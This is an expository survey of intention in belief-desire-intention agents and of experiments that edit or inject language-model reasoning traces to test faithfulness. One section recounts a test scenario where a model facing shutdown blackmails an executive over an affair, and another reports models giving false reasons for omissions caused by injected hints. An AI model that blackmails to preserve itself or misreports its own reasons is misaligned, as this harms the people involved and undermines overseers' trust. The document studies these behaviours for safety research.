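INTEND(x, a) ≡ P-GOAL( x, DONE( x, BEL(x, HAPPENS a)?; a ) )

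The question mark stands for a test, and the semicolon means "followed by". The agent is committed to having done *a* immediately after believing that it was about to do *a*. Requiring this belief excludes cases in which the agent does *a* without realising it.

The formula still allows deviant causal chains, because it requires the belief to come before the action but does not require the belief or the goal to cause the action. The climber who is horrified by his decision to let go satisfies the formula if he feels his grip failing and believes, just before his hand opens, that he is about to let go. This assumes that his hand opening counts as something he did, which the logic takes as given.

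Munindar Singh found other problems in 1992. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, an agent can't intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. After ringing an alarm, it believes it has just rung the alarm, so it can't have the persistent goal of having done so. Creel and colleagues avoid this by tying each action to an expected result. The second ring then has a new purpose, to warn whoever is in earshot by then. Singh also showed that, under the theory's assumptions, an agent's persistent goal could be certain to come true even if the agent never acted on it. Creel and colleagues add the assumption that agents don't put things off forever.

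### The interpreter

Cohen and Levesque's definition constrains how an agent with an intention behaves over time, but it leaves open what inside the agent produces that behaviour. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff described a mechanism that could produce it. In *BDI Agents* (1995), they argue that a program for a job such as managing air traffic needs to store three kinds of information. Its beliefs are a record of how things probably stand, which it needs because its sensors pick up only part of the situation at a time. Its desires are its objectives, which may conflict. Its intentions are a record of the course of action it most recently chose.

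Recording its current choice as an intention lets a program carry on with that choice and reconsider only when something significant happens. A program that followed decision theory would recalculate the best action whenever anything changed, and the situation might change again before it finished. An ordinary program would carry out its first choice to the end, even if the situation changed.

Georgeff had already worked on such a system with Amy Lansky. Georgeff and Lansky (1987), in *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, describe a mobile robot with explicitly represented beliefs, desires and intentions, which the program could therefore manipulate and reason about. Rao and Georgeff's interpreter runs a loop over such structures:

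1. Read new events, such as requests and sensor reports.
2. Update the beliefs.
3. Generate options that respond to the events.
4. Deliberate, which means selecting some of the options.
5. Adopt the selected options by adding them to the intentions.
6. Execute one step, if the intentions call for an action now.
7. Drop whatever the program has achieved or can no longer achieve.

The published loop reads new events just after the execution step and has no separate line for updating beliefs. Michael Wooldridge's textbook *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems* gives a simpler version in which the program updates its model of the world immediately after observing it.

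Rao and Georgeff admit that their idealised loop would be too slow to use, because it would have to work out the logical consequences of everything in its stores. In the practical version, people write a library of plans in advance. Each plan has a triggering event, a precondition, and a body of actions and subgoals. The program puts each plan it adopts on a stack. If the plan contains a subgoal, the program later finds a plan for that subgoal and puts it on top.

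An invented delivery robot shows how this works over two cycles.

| Step | First cycle | Second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Read events | Someone asks for a parcel to go to Room 12 | The east corridor closes; someone in Room 30 asks for the robot at once; the delivery plan needs a route |
| Update beliefs | The parcel is in the mail room | The east corridor is closed |
| Generate options | Deliver now; deliver with the noon round | Take the west corridor to Room 12; go to Room 30 |
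| Deliberate | Deliver now | Take the west corridor |
| Adopt | Load the parcel, reach Room 12, hand it over | The west route goes on top of the delivery plan |
| Execute one step | Load the parcel | Drive into the west corridor |
| Drop | Nothing | The desire to be back at the charger by ten, which the longer route makes impossible |

The program never considers the east route because that plan's precondition is false. In the second cycle, it does not reconsider whether to deliver the parcel now, and it rules out going to Room 30 because that would conflict with the delivery. The intention therefore does all three of Bratman's jobs, but only because a programmer wrote code that treats it this way.

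### How firmly to hold an intention

Rao and Georgeff distinguish three strengths of commitment. A blindly committed agent rejects any change to its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its commitments. A single-minded agent accepts changes to its beliefs and drops intentions accordingly. An open-minded agent also accepts changes to its desires.

Suppose the robot receives a message that the occupant of Room 12 has moved to another building. A blindly committed robot rejects the news and keeps going, while a single-minded or open-minded one gives up the delivery as impossible. If instead the sender no longer wants the parcel delivered, the single-minded robot still delivers it, because delivery is still possible, but the open-minded robot stops.

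Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal is close to single-minded commitment, since the agent drops the goal once it believes the goal is impossible. Confusingly, Rao and Georgeff's earlier paper *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991) calls this "fanatical" commitment.

Rao and Georgeff used single-minded commitment in OASIS, an air traffic system being tested at Sydney airport in 1995. It ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once, including one for each arriving aircraft. A sequencing agent chose the landing order and kept to it until it believed that all the aircraft had landed or that the next one could not meet its assigned time. If the wind changed but every aircraft could still arrive on time, the agent did not recalculate the order.

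*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulation built to test how much commitment is useful. A robot moves around a grid that changes unpredictably and scores points at holes, which appear and disappear. Experimenters can adjust both the robot and its world. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best strategy to depend on the robot's world.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested this in a simplified Tileworld. They compared bold robots, which finished a plan before reconsidering, with more cautious ones, which reconsidered more often. They varied how fast the world changed and measured each robot's score as a share of the points available. Bold robots did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent time reconsidering decisions that were still good. Cautious robots did better when the world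 changed quickly, because bold ones kept heading for holes that had disappeared.

Rao and Georgeff concluded that a program can strike a good balance if it can detect potentially significant changes instantly. That condition is hard to meet outside a simulated grid, because noticing that a change matters may take as much work as making a new plan. Philosophers have also asked what a program should do when it reconsiders. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, looks for principles that determine when an artificial agent ought to undo an intention it has committed to.

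### Reading the cause from the stack

Just before the robot moves in the second cycle, the top entry on its stack is "drive into the west corridor". A programmer who prints the stack then learns what will make the robot move, because the part of the program that carries out actions reads the same entry. If the programmer changes the entry to "return to the mail room", the robot returns to the mail room. Changing the robot's beliefs but not the stack doesn't affect this step, though it may affect the next cycle. Beliefs, like anything else, can influence the step only through the stack, so they have no direct effect on it in the sense of the earlier weather example.

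The printout therefore shows the cause by construction, without the program needing any insight into itself. But the printout has to come from the structure that the executor reads. A status message that a programmer wrote separately, such as "Delivering your parcel", could appear while the robot was driving back to the charger.

The stack also doesn't show why the program chose the west route. To find out, a programmer has to look at the plan's precondition, the beliefs and the deliberation code, all of which can be inspected. The programmer can then check the explanation by setting the east corridor to "open" and running the second cycle again to see whether the program still chooses the west route.

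Rao and Georgeff point out that a program can be accurately described in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions without having a separate data structure for each. They chose separate structures partly because these help when the program has to communicate with people.

A language model's written reasoning isn't guaranteed to cause its actions, because no executor reads "Need to use function get_current_weather" and carries it out. An experiment is needed to show that the sentence caused the call.

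### Language models inside the loop

An ordinary language model agent has only parts of this loop. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call the software around the model a harness. The harness takes in events and executes actions, much as Rao and Georgeff's interpreter does, but the model generates and selects the options.

The model also has no belief store like a BDI program's. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, give the example of telling a model that Google has a new chief executive. The model has no database entry to update. It can use the new fact while the fact is in its prompt, but the next user's conversation starts without it. Changing what the model retains takes further training, which is expensive and alters the model in other ways.

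Some designers therefore put explicit stores of beliefs, desires and intentions around the model. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) surveys systems that combine machine learning with BDI programs and sorts them by where the learned component sits in the loop. The component's place in the loop also determines what selects the action.

In some systems, the learned component does perceptual work that would be hard to program by hand. For example, a language model might turn a typed message into an entry in the belief store. The deliberation code still selects the action from a library of plans. If the model wrongly records that the east corridor is open, the robot may set off down it. The printed stack will still correctly show the intention that sent it there, and anyone who inspects the belief store can find the false belief.

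In *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, Nowaczyk (2025) gives the model a larger role. His example is an agent that looks after the electric power systems of autonomous service vehicles. When one overheats, a generative model proposes an explanation, such as fast charging in hot weather, and a plan. The plan is to fetch detailed temperature readings, simulate the outcome, and restrict how the vehicle operates if the risk is too high. A verifier checks the explanation against known failures and the tool calls against policy. Other code checks each call's format and runs the simulation. If the predicted risk exceeds a set limit, a supervisor component authorises the restriction. If any check fails, the agent stops and calls a person.

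In this design, the model selects the plan the agent considers, and the surrounding code determines whether each step goes ahead. The supervisor's risk limit is the last check before the vehicle's operation changes. But a check that can only accept or reject a plan doesn't explain why the model proposed this plan rather than another that would also have passed. The reason lies in the model, and the written explanation accompanying the plan may or may not state it correctly.

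In the "generative BDI" designs that Agiollo and Omicini attribute to Ricci and colleagues, generative models help manage the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. If a model deliberates, it selects the action, and the rest of the program stores its choice and carries it out. The stack still shows what the agent will do next, but programmers can no longer find out why by reading the deliberation code.

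The model has the most control in ReAct, a widely used pattern that Nowaczyk also describes. The model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls, and reads each result before continuing. It selects every action within the limits the harness imposes. Unless the harness stores a plan and acts on it, an earlier decision affects later actions only through the text in the prompt and the model's processing of it.

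Nowaczyk equates an agent's intentions with its "active plans and tool calls". This is a reasonable way to organise a program, but it shows nothing about the language model. If a developer replaced the model with code that picked permitted tool calls at random, the queue of plans and calls would still determine what the agent does next. The surrounding code could still limit when the queue's entries are reconsidered and reject incompatible ones. If doing those jobs is enough to have intentions, the whole system has them whatever generates the entries, which leaves open whether the language model has intentions of its own.

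Calling a queue "intentions" can mislead readers about how the system works. Suppose two agents each keep a list under that heading. The first agent's harness executes the top entry. The second agent's harness only copies the list into the prompt, and the model then writes a new tool call, which need not be on the list. For the second agent, the entries are more text that may influence the model, much like a reasoning trace. Editing the top entry is a simple way to tell the agents apart, because the first agent's next action will be whatever the entry now specifies, while the second agent's may not change.

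Agiollo and Omicini apply the terms more generously. They treat the written descriptions of the world that many language model agents keep as belief bases, even where the designers never mention beliefs. They want to keep these concepts because they think developers who abandon them will build less reliable systems. They may be right about reliability, but even if it is useful to divide a program into beliefs, desires and intentions, that is not evidence that the model inside it works the same way.

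### Four accounts of the last cause

For each account, the table lists the cause closest to the action and what researchers would have to find for the account to apply to a language model agent. Davidson claimed only that the primary reason is a cause of the action, and allowed that a triggering event, such as a driver noticing his turn, could come between the two.

| Account | Last cause | What one would have to find in a language model agent |
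|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | A desire, which perception or thought of something attainable sets off | A state that works like a desire, becomes active when the agent detects a way to satisfy it, and triggers the tool call |
| Davidson | A primary reason: a desire and a matching belief | Separate states that work like a desire and a belief and together produce the call, in the right way, when other pairs would have fitted it equally well |
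| Bratman | An intention that settles what to do | A state that forms before the call, persists through minor changes, rules out incompatible actions and controls the call |
| BDI program | The stored intention that the executor reads | A stored entry that determines the next action, so that changing the entry changes the action |

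## Experiments that change the written reasoning

A programmer can change what a belief-desire-intention program does by editing the top entry on its stack. Researchers try the same with language models by editing the reasoning trace and checking whether the answer or action changes. It often does, but how much the trace seems to matter depends heavily on the kind of edit.

### Four early tests

Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic set the pattern for these experiments in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They made four kinds of edit to the written reasoning, each meant to rule out a different way it could mislead.

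Researchers cut a model's written reasoning short and made it answer at once. If the answer is the same after two sentences as after twenty, the other eighteen may be a rationalisation. They also inserted a mistake and let the model continue, because a model that still reaches the same answer may be ignoring its reasoning. They paraphrased the reasoning to test whether its benefit came from some peculiarity of wording that a human reader would miss. Finally, they replaced it with meaningless filler, because a model does more computation before answering when more tokens come first, and this alone might explain why reasoning helps. According to *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, models sometimes ignored their written reasoning entirely in these experiments.

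Those models reasoned in writing because a prompt told them to. Developers have since trained models to reason before they answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) repeated the cutting test on one of these, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using ten hard mathematics problems that it solves between a quarter and three quarters of the time. They interrupted its reasoning after each sentence and made it give a final answer 100 times at each point. The answers changed most after sentences in which the model did a calculation. On problems this hard, the model does not seem to have settled its answer before it began to write.

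However, cutting the reasoning short can miss the influence of earlier sentences. Suppose the model needs a certain calculation to get the right answer and always does it near the end. Every earlier interruption then produces a wrong answer, so the test can't show which earlier sentence led the model to that calculation. The right answer also appears to come from the calculation, even though an earlier plan may have made that answer inevitable.

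### Injecting a reason

The experiment in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, from March 2026, adds text to the trace. The researchers wrote 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Each list has one item that the models almost always include, which for the scientists is Einstein. The researchers placed a hint to leave that item out at the start of the trace. The extreme version of the hint gave hatred of humans as the reason. The plausible version gave a milder reason, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name. They drew 100 samples per request from each of three open models in each condition, for 45,000 lists in all.

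| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists with the item, no hint | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Lists with the item, extreme hint | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Lists with the item, plausible hint | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Replies disclosing an extreme hint | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Replies disclosing a plausible hint | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The hints clearly changed the lists, but the instruction to omit the item probably had much more effect than the reason given for it. The Qwen models dropped the item nearly as often for a mild reason as for a hateful one. DeepSeek-R1 dropped it more often for the hateful reason, but those hints were also worded more forcefully, with "must" and capital letters, so the wording alone may explain the difference.

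The model treated the hint differently depending on where it appeared. In a case study, a hint in the user's prompt led the model to write that the user wanted Lincoln excluded. When the same hint appeared in its reasoning trace, the model wrote "I should avoid Lincoln".

The researchers then asked the model why the item was missing. They counted a reply as disclosure only if it restated the injected reason and presented it as the model's own. Most replies gave a different reason, such as that the list favoured scientists who did most of their work in the twentieth century. These reasons were mostly false explanations of the omissions.

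The "won't" in the title suggests that the models could have reported the reason but withheld it. The results for Qwen3-235B give this some support, because it disclosed plausible reasons four times as often as extreme ones, so it could often report what was in its trace. Qwen3-8B rarely disclosed either kind, and a simpler explanation is that it produced a likely-sounding reason without drawing on the trace. The figures for DeepSeek-R1 may be too low, because some of the follow-up questions were apparently about an item that the list did contain. There were 30,000 follow-up replies in the study, the same as the total number of lists written with a hint.

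### Text the model would not have written

None of these models would normally write that it hates humans. If inserting such a sentence changes the answer, that shows text in the trace can control the answer, but not that the model's usual text does. A null result is also hard to interpret, because the model may treat a sentence that doesn't fit as a mistake and continue as before.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) calls an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text at that point, and off-policy if not. To make on-policy edits, the researchers resample the model's next sentence many times from the same point and keep the versions that do what they want, such as expressing doubt. The model's later computation depends only on the tokens in the sequence, so a given sentence has the same effect whether a person or the model wrote it. Resampling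 matters because it changes which sentences the researchers test.

They compared the two methods in simulated office scenarios in which a model may blackmail an executive or report his misconduct. They inserted sentences into the traces that expressed attitudes such as doubt, ethical concern or a wish to pause. Foreign sentences, which were written by hand or taken from other models or the same model's other traces, hardly changed the outcome. Resampled sentences changed it much more and in some cases eliminated blackmail. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored about a quarter of the foreign sentences but only 11% of the resampled ones. For instance, after a handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this", it kept discussing who held the keycard.

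Foreign text sometimes has more effect than the model's own. On mathematics problems, the model ignored only 9% of handwritten sentences, compared with 32% of resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. The hints about Einstein also had large effects, presumably because an explicit order at the start of a trace is harder to ignore than a mild doubt in the middle of a plan. Researchers who find no effect from handwritten text should therefore try the model's own text before concluding that the trace has no effect.

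### How much one sentence contributes

Resampling can also measure the effect of a sentence that the model wrote unprompted. Bogdan and colleagues run the model 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it, so that in the second set the model writes something in its place. Many of these replacements make the same point in other words and show nothing about what happens without it. The researchers therefore keep only replacements that differ in meaning, which they judge by converting sentences into lists of numbers and comparing those. They define the counterfactual importance of a sentence S as

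importance(S) = D_KL[ p(outcome | replacement differs from S) ‖ p(outcome | S) ]

D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution, P, is from another, Q. It is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's probability under P times ln(P/Q). It is zero when the sentence does not change the distribution.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The weather agent writes "I should check current conditions" and goes on to call its tool in 90 of 100 runs. Starting just before that sentence, it writes something similar in 60 of 100 runs and calls the tool in 54 of them. In the other 40 runs it writes something different and calls the tool in 16. Counting all the replacements, the call rate without the sentence is 70%:

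0.70 × ln(0.70/0.90) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.10) ≈ 0.15

Counting only the 40 that differ in meaning, it is 40%:

0.40 × ln(0.40/0.90) + 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.10) ≈ 0.75

By this measure, sentences that make a plan or go back to an earlier step mattered more than those that recall facts or calculate. With cutting, calculations had ranked first. The two results are compatible because a plan to calculate something makes the calculation likely to follow, so the calculation's effect counts toward the plan in resampling but toward the calculation itself in cutting.

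A model may also drop an idea and return to it later. Suppose that in 20 of the 40 different runs, the weather agent comes back to the idea of checking and calls the tool 14 times, while in the other 20 the idea never returns and it calls the tool twice. If we count only the runs where the idea never returns, the call rate is 10% and the importance rises to about 1.76. Macar and colleagues call this stricter version counterfactual++ importance. They also measure an idea's resilience, which is the number of rounds of resampling it takes before the idea stops returning.

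The stricter measure has a drawback. Whether an idea returns depends on how the rest of the run goes, so runs in which it doesn't return may differ in other ways. If the model never writes a plan to do something during a run, it will seldom end up doing it, whatever causes such plans.

### The blackmail scenario

Macar and colleagues applied these measures to a scenario adapted from a 2025 study of "agentic misalignment" by Aengus Lynch and colleagues. The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email for a consulting firm. Alex learns from the emails that the firm will wipe it at 5 p.m., seven minutes after the session starts, that only the chief technology officer, Kyle Johnson, can prevent this, and that Johnson is hiding an affair. For each of four open models, the researchers collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and ran 100 continuations for each sentence. They sorted the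 outcomes into six kinds, from explicit blackmail to acceptance of the shutdown, and the sentences by their role in the reasoning.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had almost no effect. They disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling, sooner than any other kind. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, which would correspond to a shift of two to four percentage points in an even choice between two outcomes. Inserting such sentences, whether foreign or resampled, also barely changed the blackmail rate. Sentences that identified leverage ("Kyle is having an affair") or contained a plan to use it had more influence.

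This contrast appears only with the stricter measure; with the simpler one, all kinds of sentence mattered about equally. Plans also score high partly because a model can hardly blackmail someone without writing down the threat at some point. The low score for self-preservation is more trustworthy, because selecting runs without that idea would, if anything, have exaggerated its effect.

The sentences in these traces that state a survival motive had very little effect on whether the model blackmailed Johnson. This removes one reason to conclude that it blackmailed him in order to survive, as a reader of the traces naturally would. Macar and colleagues suggest that the sentences are closer to rationalisations, but they call the result a null finding and do not treat it as definitive, since they measured only text and the model's internal representations may differ from it.

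Another reason for caution is that the sentences about leverage supply Aristotle's premise of the possible, while those about survival supply his premise of the good. Aristotle observed that people skip obvious premises, and a thirsty animal doesn't need to be reminded that it is thirsty. If the emails had already disposed the model to prevent the wipe, deleting "My primary goal is survival" would leave that disposition in place. The deletion would also make no difference if the model had no such disposition and was completing a familiar kind of story. The plans often state the aim themselves, so it can remain in the trace after the declarations about survival are deleted. For example, one plan is to expose the affair unless Johnson "cancels the wipe".

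Editing the trace therefore can't settle whether survival was the motive. Changing the emails would help more. If the firm called off the wipe and the model still blackmailed Johnson, survival would be a poor explanation. If the blackmail stopped, the threat of the wipe must have mattered, but we still wouldn't know whether anything in the model works like a desire to survive.

### Influences that a trace carries without naming them

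Macar and colleagues also used resampling to track the influence of a hint that the trace never mentions. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. They chose 40 questions where the hint raised the rate of that answer by at least ten percentage points, and for each question they picked a trace that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then pasted the first sentence of the trace under the question without the hint and let the model finish 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, and so on. This setup is the mixed condition from the earlier worked example.

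The more of the trace they pasted into a prompt without the hint, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The hint had apparently influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. For example, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning, in contrast to inventing a justification for an answer that is already fixed. At least part of the hint's effect must have passed through the written reasoning, because pasting that reasoning reproduced the effect without the hint. These traces were therefore both causally effective and incomplete. The questions are not typical, though, because hints of this kind usually don't change the answer.

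The team found something similar in job applications. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. Each CV was tested with names typical of Black or white women or men, with nothing else changed. Remarks in the trace that the decision was only about whether to interview the person raised the chance of a yes for all eight CVs, by up to 7.5 percentage points. On one CV, noting that the candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered it by 5.9 points. Models virtually never mention race or gender in such decisions, yet the sentences in the trace accounted on average for 77.5% of the difference between candidates with Black women's names and those with white men's names. This figure is weaker evidence than the others, because it comes from a regression without an intervention, and the mediation was statistically significant for only five of the eight CVs.

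The text closest to a decision may have the least effect on it. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a no 99% of the time but had a minuscule effect, because earlier sentences had already determined the answer.

### Reasoning before and after an action

Lin and colleagues (September 2026) tested how changing the written reasoning of a driving model affects its actions. The model receives camera images of an underground car park and issues a command such as "turn right". With its own reasoning traces, it scored 72.1% on F1, a standard measure that penalises both wrong commands and missed ones. The score fell to 11.8% when the researchers replaced every trace with the same text recommending a right turn, and to 16.8% when they kept the model's own traces and reversed only the direction words.

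The second edit doesn't establish Lin and colleagues' claim that the model follows the conclusion of its reasoning and does not merely match words. The traces end by stating the command ("the navigation decision is to turn left"), so a model that copied the last direction word would fail in the same way. The experiment shows that the words in the trace control the command. But the model might have chosen a left turn before it wrote anything, in which case the trace only carried that choice to the command.

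The trace affected the model's output much less in a second task, plotting a path toward a target such as a parked car. Replacing the trace raised the average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. In a version of the filler test, the team also replaced the reasoning with padding of the same length. This typically cut the probability of the correct command to about a sixth, but lowered the probability of the correct path by only about 9%.

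Lin and colleagues then reversed the order, so that the model decided first and explained afterwards. A model trained this way scored 74.5% on the car park task, compared with 72.1% for a model that reasoned first and 73.5% for one that did not reason. These models had different training, so Lin and colleagues do not regard the comparison as a clean test of order. A model trained on a mixture of both orders gives a cleaner test, because the same weights produce both results. It scored 71.7% when it reasoned first and 74.0% when it decided first. In a robot manipulation test, separately trained models succeeded in 69.2% of trials when deciding first, 67.1% when reasoning first and 62.0% without reasoning.

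So the model could make good decisions without a written trace, but when it wrote the trace first, the trace controlled its decisions. The need for a trace also varied with the model, since an earlier, weaker version improved from 63.7% to 68.9% when it reasoned first. The tasks were short, and a written plan may matter more in longer ones.

The best-known test of agents that alternate reasoning with actions is an older one from 2024, in which Mudit Verma, Siddhant Bhambri and Subbarao Kambhampati varied the reasoning in the worked examples in ReAct prompts. They found that success depended little on the content of the reasoning and much more on how closely the examples resembled the task. This is evidence against the idea that ReAct works because the examples contain good reasoning. It provides little evidence about whether a particular trace caused a particular tool call, because the researchers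 changed the examples in the prompt, not the agent's own trace.

### Traces that help without being valid

A trace might influence the answer and still not mean what it appears to mean. This is hard to check in ordinary traces. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used arithmetic puzzles from a program that records which quantities each answer depends on, so software can check every step. They trained small models (124 million parameters) on correct traces for puzzles of up to 15 operations.

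At 15 operations, 0.5% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. At 23 operations, more than in any training puzzle, 31.6% did. About half of those traces were correct in form and arithmetic but did not fit the puzzle, nearly always because a step used the wrong quantities. The check rejects such a step even if the wrong quantity happens to have the right value. The software could not parse most of the other invalid traces.

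The researchers also trained models on damaged traces. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. A model that always answered zero would score about 15%.

| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 |
| All scrambled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
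| Taken from another puzzle | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 |

The model trained on 30% scrambled traces never wrote a valid one, yet at 15 operations it did three times as well as the model with no trace. A trace can therefore help without being a correct derivation. Puduppully and colleagues cite similar findings from maze planning and question answering.

The meaning of the trace may still matter, because the scrambled part still contains the names and values, and the rest is intact. The model did worse with traces that had no useful content, either taken from another puzzle or scrambled throughout, than with no trace, so extra tokens alone did not help in this experiment. The best explanation for the 82% score with another puzzle's traces is that the model could solve easy puzzles without any trace. Puduppully and colleagues conclude that the meaning of traces matters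 for puzzles harder than those in training.

Their results are more damaging to another inference, that a model must be planning if its traces contain no unneeded steps. Models trained on these puzzles usually compute only the quantities they need, which earlier researchers took as a sign of planning, but the training traces had no unneeded steps either. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that computed every quantity, only 40% of its traces at 15 operations were free of unneeded steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model. When they asked the original model about a different quantity in the same puzzle, it sometimes still computed steps toward the quantity in the original question, so some of what looked like choosing relevant steps was habit.

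An invalid trace can still be faithful if it accurately records a faulty computation. It's also possible for a trace to be valid but omit how the model reached its answer. Puduppully and colleagues tested neither possibility, and they warn against applying their figures directly to the largest models.

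## Experiments that plant a known cause and check the stated reason

Editing a trace can show that its words influence the answer, but an influential trace may still give the wrong reasons. To check the reasons, researchers need to know at least one true cause without relying on what the subject says, so they introduce one. They add a cue to some of the cases, confirm that it changed the choices, and check whether the stated reasons mention it. This meets part of Davidson's challenge, because it identifies one actual cause when several reasons would fit the choice. Psychologists used this design on people decades before anyone tried it on language models.

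### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a consumer survey in which 52 passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered, usually with a worried glance. (The researchers had been trying to influence people with scent, which failed, and found the position effect by accident.)

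*Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* reports that the four pairs, from left to right, received 12, 17, 31 and 40% of the choices. With 52 people, that is 6, 9, 16 and 21 choices, while an even split would be 13 each. Position therefore accounts for at least 8 of the 21 choices of the rightmost pair, but nobody can tell which of the 21 people it influenced.

In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. The word pairs raised the frequency of the intended answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

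People also cited causes that had no detectable effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read an upsetting scene from a novel, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted nearly the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own responses by asking what would plausibly cause them, and are right when the true cause is plausible.

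They acknowledged that they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than their subjects' reports. They also acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that the planted cue may have been a minor cause, so people who named something else may have named a more important one.

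Later research casts doubt on the preference for the right. *Right-side Bias* cites a 2006 replication with mixed results, and in *Preferring the One in the Middle*, people choosing among five identical pairs of socks arranged vertically preferred the middle pair. So position can affect choices, but the preferred position varies with the setup. The claim that people don't notice the effect rests on separate evidence from a small sample of 52 shoppers.

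Philosophers have a different objection. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study tests whether people know the psychological causes of their deciding, whereas introspection is about the deciding itself. Suppose a shopper says she chose the right-hand pair because it felt softer. She may have believed this, and the belief may have caused her choice. She would then be right about her reason in Davidson's sense and unaware only of what produced the belief. The study can't exclude this, so it is stronger evidence that people miss remote causes of their choices than that they misreport their reasons.

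People do better when researchers ask about the process of choosing. In five studies reported in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between options that differed in several respects, such as homes to rent, and then to report how they had chosen. The researchers inferred the actual process from the pattern of choices. People's reports were often accurate, and more accurate than informed observers' guesses. Someone can evidently know how much weight they gave to rent and location without knowing what made a particular flat seem pleasant.

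### Swapped photographs and split brains

In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the person why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Some gave reasons that could not have been the original ones, because they cited features that only the rejected face had. One man said he liked the earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none.

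The earrings can't have been why he chose a woman who wasn't wearing any. This study of choice blindness is therefore a better answer to the objection about the stockings than the stocking study itself. Some doubt remains about how people understood the question. A person holding a photograph might describe what is appealing about it, without trying to remember the choice.

Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux reported a more extreme case in the 1970s. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of a patient's brain to treat his epilepsy. The researchers showed a chicken claw to the left half, which controlled his speech, and a snow scene to the right half. His right hand picked a picture of a chicken and his left hand a picture of a shovel. When asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that one needs a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The left half had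 not seen the snow, so it could not have reported the likely cause of his choosing the shovel. The case shows that a person can fluently explain an action without the relevant information, but not how often this happens in people with intact brains.

### Three kinds of unfaithfulness

Researchers call a model's reasoning trace unfaithful for at least three reasons, and each takes a different experiment to detect. Suppose a user says the answer to a medical question is probably (B), and the model answers (B).

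| Failure | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Omitting a cause | The remark changed the answer, but the trace never mentions it | Plant the cause, confirm its effect, and read the trace |
| Naming a false cause | The trace credits the patient's age, but the model would answer (B) at any age | Change the age and see whether the answer changes |
| Giving an idle argument | The trace argues soundly from the symptoms to (B), but the argument played no part in the answer | Replace the argument and see whether the answer changes |

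The shoppers left out a cause, while the readers of the novel and the man who liked earrings gave false ones. It is hardest to show that a written argument had no effect on the action, because finding no change after editing the trace is weak evidence.

### Hints in multiple-choice questions

Current models still follow planted hints and often don't mention them. The most recent evidence is *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a write-up from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. It repeats an experiment from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) on thirty models, up to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

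Each question comes from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, or GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. The researchers add one of six hints that points to a particular option.

| Hint | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The user says they think the answer is that option |
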